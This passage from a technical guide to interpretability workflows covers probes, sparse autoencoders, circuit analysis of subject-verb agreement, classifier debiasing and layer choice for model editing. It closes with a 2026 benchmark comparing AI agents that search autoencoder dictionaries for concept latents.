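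The final claim should not be stronger than the evidence. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the methods supported. After stage 3, a researcher can write that grammatical number is linearly readable at a certain layer. After a successful swap in stage 6, the researcher can add that changing this direction changes the verb in sentences of the tested kinds.

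### Two branches

For a known concept, the usual route is stages 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The autoencoder can be skipped if the aim is only to detect the concept and good labels exist, since probes did at least as well in the comparisons above. It is also a poor choice for a rare concept, which it may have missed. It is hard to justify training an autoencoder just to confirm a probe direction that has already passed stage 6. An autoencoder is worth trying when the probe fails on new kinds of text or its direction has unexpected side effects, since both suggest that the direction mixes several concepts.

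For an unknown concept, the researcher follows stages 1, 2, 4 and 5, then 3 and 6. Once a latent has a plausible name, the researcher can treat the concept as known, write new labelled examples, train a probe and check whether it agrees with the latent. If there is also no behaviour to measure, as in a search for odd patterns in a dataset, stage 2 is impossible and a published dictionary is a sensible starting point.

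### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70m

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) traced subject-verb agreement through latents instead of heads or neurons. It used pairs such as "The athlete that the managers like" and "The athletes that the managers like". The metric was the difference in log-probability between the singular and plural verb forms.

They carried out stages 2 and 5 together. They trained autoencoders for the embeddings and for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of all six layers. That made 19 dictionaries of 32,768 latents, each trained on about 2 billion tokens. Attribution patching estimates the effect of latent i as

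IE(i) ≈ (zi(x′) − zi(x)) · (g·di)

where g is the gradient of the metric with respect to the activation. Scoring hundreds of thousands of latents this way takes little more work than scoring a few components. The estimates were too low in some early parts of the network, so they used integrated gradients with ten points. They also kept each reconstruction error as a separate part of the circuit, because the errors held 1% to 15% of the variance.

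On held-out sentences, latent circuits with fewer than 100 parts reproduced most of the model's preference for the right verb. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 parts to reproduce half of it. Ablating a few parts of the latent circuits was enough to destroy the preference, but it took ablating hundreds of neurons to do the same in the neuron circuits.

The contrast is probably smaller than it appears from these numbers. Each reconstruction error counts as one part but consists of 512 numbers, and removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Also, the "neurons" were coordinates of the same activations that the autoencoders took as input, including MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues got far smaller circuits by using the coordinates inside the MLP instead.

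Marks and colleagues then interpreted every part of a smaller circuit for sentences with a relative clause. Some latents detected the subject's number and promoted matching verbs. Others detected the start of a clause or prepositional phrase, and attention moved the number information to the end of that clause or phrase. The circuit shared more than 85% of its latents with the one for prepositional phrases, so the model handles the two structures in much the same way. But the relative-clause circuit, which had 86 parts, had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it leaves most of the behaviour unexplained.

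A probe would help here, because splitting its end-of-clause score with the formula from stage 5 would show how much of the readable number information is in these latents and how much is in the error.

Kharlapenko et al. (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits for Studying In-Context Learning*, adapted the method to Gemma 1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters. They studied how the model learns a task from examples in its prompt, and found latents that detect the task and are causally linked to latents that carry it out.

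### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The second experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits* follows the branch for an unknown concept. Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70m's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They aimed to remove any unintended signal of this kind without using examples that separate gender from profession.

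They built a 67-latent circuit for the classifier's accuracy and read the texts and output tokens associated with each latent. They judged 55 of the latents irrelevant to profession, including one that responded to female-associated words in women's biographies and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". They set these 55 latents to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives accuracy in percent. The ideal for gender is 50, because profession and gender are unrelated in the test data.

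| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 latents removed by judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

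Choosing latents by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them using gender labels. The researchers couldn't choose neurons by judgement because they could interpret almost none of them.

The retraining step also partly tests whether the removal worked. Marks and colleagues retrained the classifier on the original biographies, where gender still predicted the label perfectly. If gender had remained easy to read, the new classifier would probably have relied on it again, but its accuracy on gender fell further. A probe trained directly on gender labels would be a stricter test.

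The autoencoders may not have been necessary. Many of the latents in the circuit detected gendered pronouns and names, which are visible in the text. The post *SHIFT relies on token level features to de bias Bias in Bios* reports that the result doesn't require sparse autoencoders. It argues that the dataset is too simple to validate the method, not that the method is bad. Marks and colleagues' own results also suggest this, since a baseline classifier that saw only each biography's similarity to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "university", reached 83.3% on profession. However, that baseline requires knowing which keywords matter, while reading latents can reveal a signal nobody expected.

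### When the tools disagree

If a probe reads a concept well but deleting its direction changes nothing, the deletion has often left the concept readable, as in most of Jiang's networks. The first step is therefore to train a new probe on the edited activations. If the new probe fails, the information may still reach the output from other token positions, or later layers may compensate. Deleting the concept at several positions at once tests for this. The metric could also be the wrong one, since PolarBERT's latent for bright, clean events affected one output but not the other. If none of these explanations holds, the researcher can conclude that the tested behaviour doesn't depend on the concept at that place.

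In the opposite case, ablating a component destroys the behaviour, but a linear probe can't read the concept from it. The replacement value may have caused the damage, in which case using the mean or an optimal constant instead would reduce it. Swapping the component's output between paired sentences tests whether it carries the concept. If the swap transfers the concept's value, the component encodes the concept in a form that a linear probe can't read, and the next step is a small nonlinear probe with a control task. If the swap has no effect, the component probably does something that both sentences need, such as detecting that a verb comes next.

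When a probe succeeds but no single latent does, the formula from stage 5 distinguishes the likely reasons. If most of the probe's separation comes from the reconstruction error, the dictionary has lost the concept, and a dictionary for another layer may contain it. If many latents contribute a little each, the dictionary may have split the concept among them, or the concept may be a combination of things that the network represents separately. In either case, the probe's direction can go to stage 6.

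Removing a latent with a convincing name may also have no effect. The researcher should first check whether the latent was active on the test inputs. Other latents with similar directions may also compensate for its removal, in which case the researcher should remove them as a group. Increasing the latent on inputs where it is normally inactive tests whether it can change the output. If it can't, it may still be a good detector, but the researcher should not describe it as controlling the behaviour.

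### Objections to the order

The place where a behaviour is located may not be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, completed correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of denoising. In one example, a model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered this to 0.001. They then restored the original MLP outputs a few layers at a time to see where the probability recovered.

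They also used ROME, which edits the weights of a single MLP layer, to replace each fact with a false one, and repeated this at nine layers. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

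The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variance must come from the difference between the last layer and the others. When editing works at almost every layer, there is little for tracing to predict. But the researchers also tested fine-tuning and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left more variance for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

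Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They still see some use in tracing, which helped show the role of the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

Their result doesn't change the order of the workflow for someone who wants to know where a model carries information. Someone who wants to edit or steer the model should take the token positions from stage 2, but choose the layer by trying the edit at many layers on the validation set.

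A second objection concerns probe scores. On the bracket-depth task, Jiang deleted the probe's direction at each layer of three fine-tuned models in turn.

| Model | Layers | Best layer for reading | Most damaging layer | Accuracy lost there (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 11 | 7 | 30.2 |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | 23 | 19 | 46.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22 | 9 | 21.2 |

At Mamba's best probe layer, the deletion lowered the score by only 0.67 points. The drops had standard deviations of about 20 points across training runs, and deleting one direction doesn't test necessity. Still, in all three models, the best probe layer came after the layer where deletion did the most damage. A researcher who takes only the best probe layer to stage 6 may therefore miss the effect, so several layers should go forward, including earlier ones.

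Some researchers start with a dictionary instead of components. Marks and colleagues argue that heads and neurons usually have too many roles to explain anything. Others start with an attribution graph, which estimates how latents influence one another and the output on a single prompt. If dictionaries exist for every layer, stages 2 and 5 can be merged, as Marks and colleagues did in their agreement experiment. The analysis then has to include the reconstruction errors, and patching whole components becomes a check that the dictionaries haven't missed anything important.

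A dictionary can also help researchers find a question to study. Marks and colleagues took texts on which Pythia-70m confidently predicted the next token, grouped them by the model's internal activity, and built circuits for thousands of these groups. In one group, the model always predicted "to". The circuit showed two separate mechanisms, one for phrases like "They were excited to" and another for phrases like "They asked us to". In such a search, stage 1 comes after the first look at the model, and the metric and test data have to come from texts that were not used to form the group.

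Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit can match a model's average performance on a task while describing individual examples poorly. They also point out that researchers tend to pick tasks that are easy to define and study. A single-prompt graph avoids the first problem because it involves no averaging, but a general claim requires repeating the analysis on many prompts. Stage 2 results should likewise include both the average effect and how much effects vary between pairs.

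### AI agents that search for latents

By 2026, several groups had built AI agents that explain latents, search for them or analyse circuits. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ten agents on the kind of search done in stage 5. In each task, the agent received a concept, such as Portuguese text or clinical symptoms, and had to choose the best matching latent from a dictionary of 131,072 for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It could write test texts, up to 64 per request, and see which latents they activated. Each agent attempted each of the 20 tasks three times.

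The benchmark compares the agent's latent with one chosen by experts and gives three scores. The rank score measures how strongly the latent responds to the concept relative to the rest of the dictionary, with the experts' choice set at 100. Selectivity is 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1), where AUROC measures how well the latent separates texts that express the concept from texts that don't, including easily confused ones such as English texts about Portuguese. For steering, a language model rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the output expresses the concept. The steering score is the gain in this rating over no steering or a random direction of equal length, whichever is higher, as a percentage of 4.

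| Chosen by | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 85.6 | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

The agents came close to the experts on selectivity but achieved only about half the experts' steering effect. Tan and colleagues conclude that agents lag in causal validation. The design doesn't really test this, because the agents could measure activations but couldn't steer the model before submitting an answer, whereas some of the experts' latents came from public steering presets. The gap mainly shows that activations alone poorly predict which latent will steer well, which is why the workflow includes stage 6.

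The rank score can also undervalue a good choice. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a latent that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the experts' latent (88.8 against 85.0). The chosen latent scored only 4 on rank because its activations were weak.

Some of the agents' experiments were well designed. When searching for a latent for cats, Claude Opus 5 found one that responded to sentences about cats with a strength of 33. It then tested the latent on "Copycat killer", which produced a response of 44, and "Catalytic converter", which produced 25. It concluded that the latent detected the letters "cat", rejected it and then found the one the experts had chosen.

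In other cases, an agent ran the right test but misread the result. When searching for a latent that represents Portuguese, Opus 5 submitted one that had responded more strongly to the agent's own English control (4.5) than to the Portuguese original (3.8). GLM-5.2 chose a latent for clinical symptoms that responded with a strength of 70 to a medical history containing no symptoms, and dismissed this as negligible in its report. Testing more candidates didn't reliably improve scores either. Gemini 3.8 Flash tested an average of 67 candidates per task and Kimi K3 tested 32, but Gemini's overall score was six points lower.

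A simple rule in code could catch errors like these by rejecting any latent that responds about as strongly to a control text as to the concept. A steering tool that works on validation prompts would also help agents discard latents that respond selectively but that steering shows have no effect. The benchmark scores had a rank correlation of 0.8 with a general index of model ability, so more capable models may make fewer of these mistakes.
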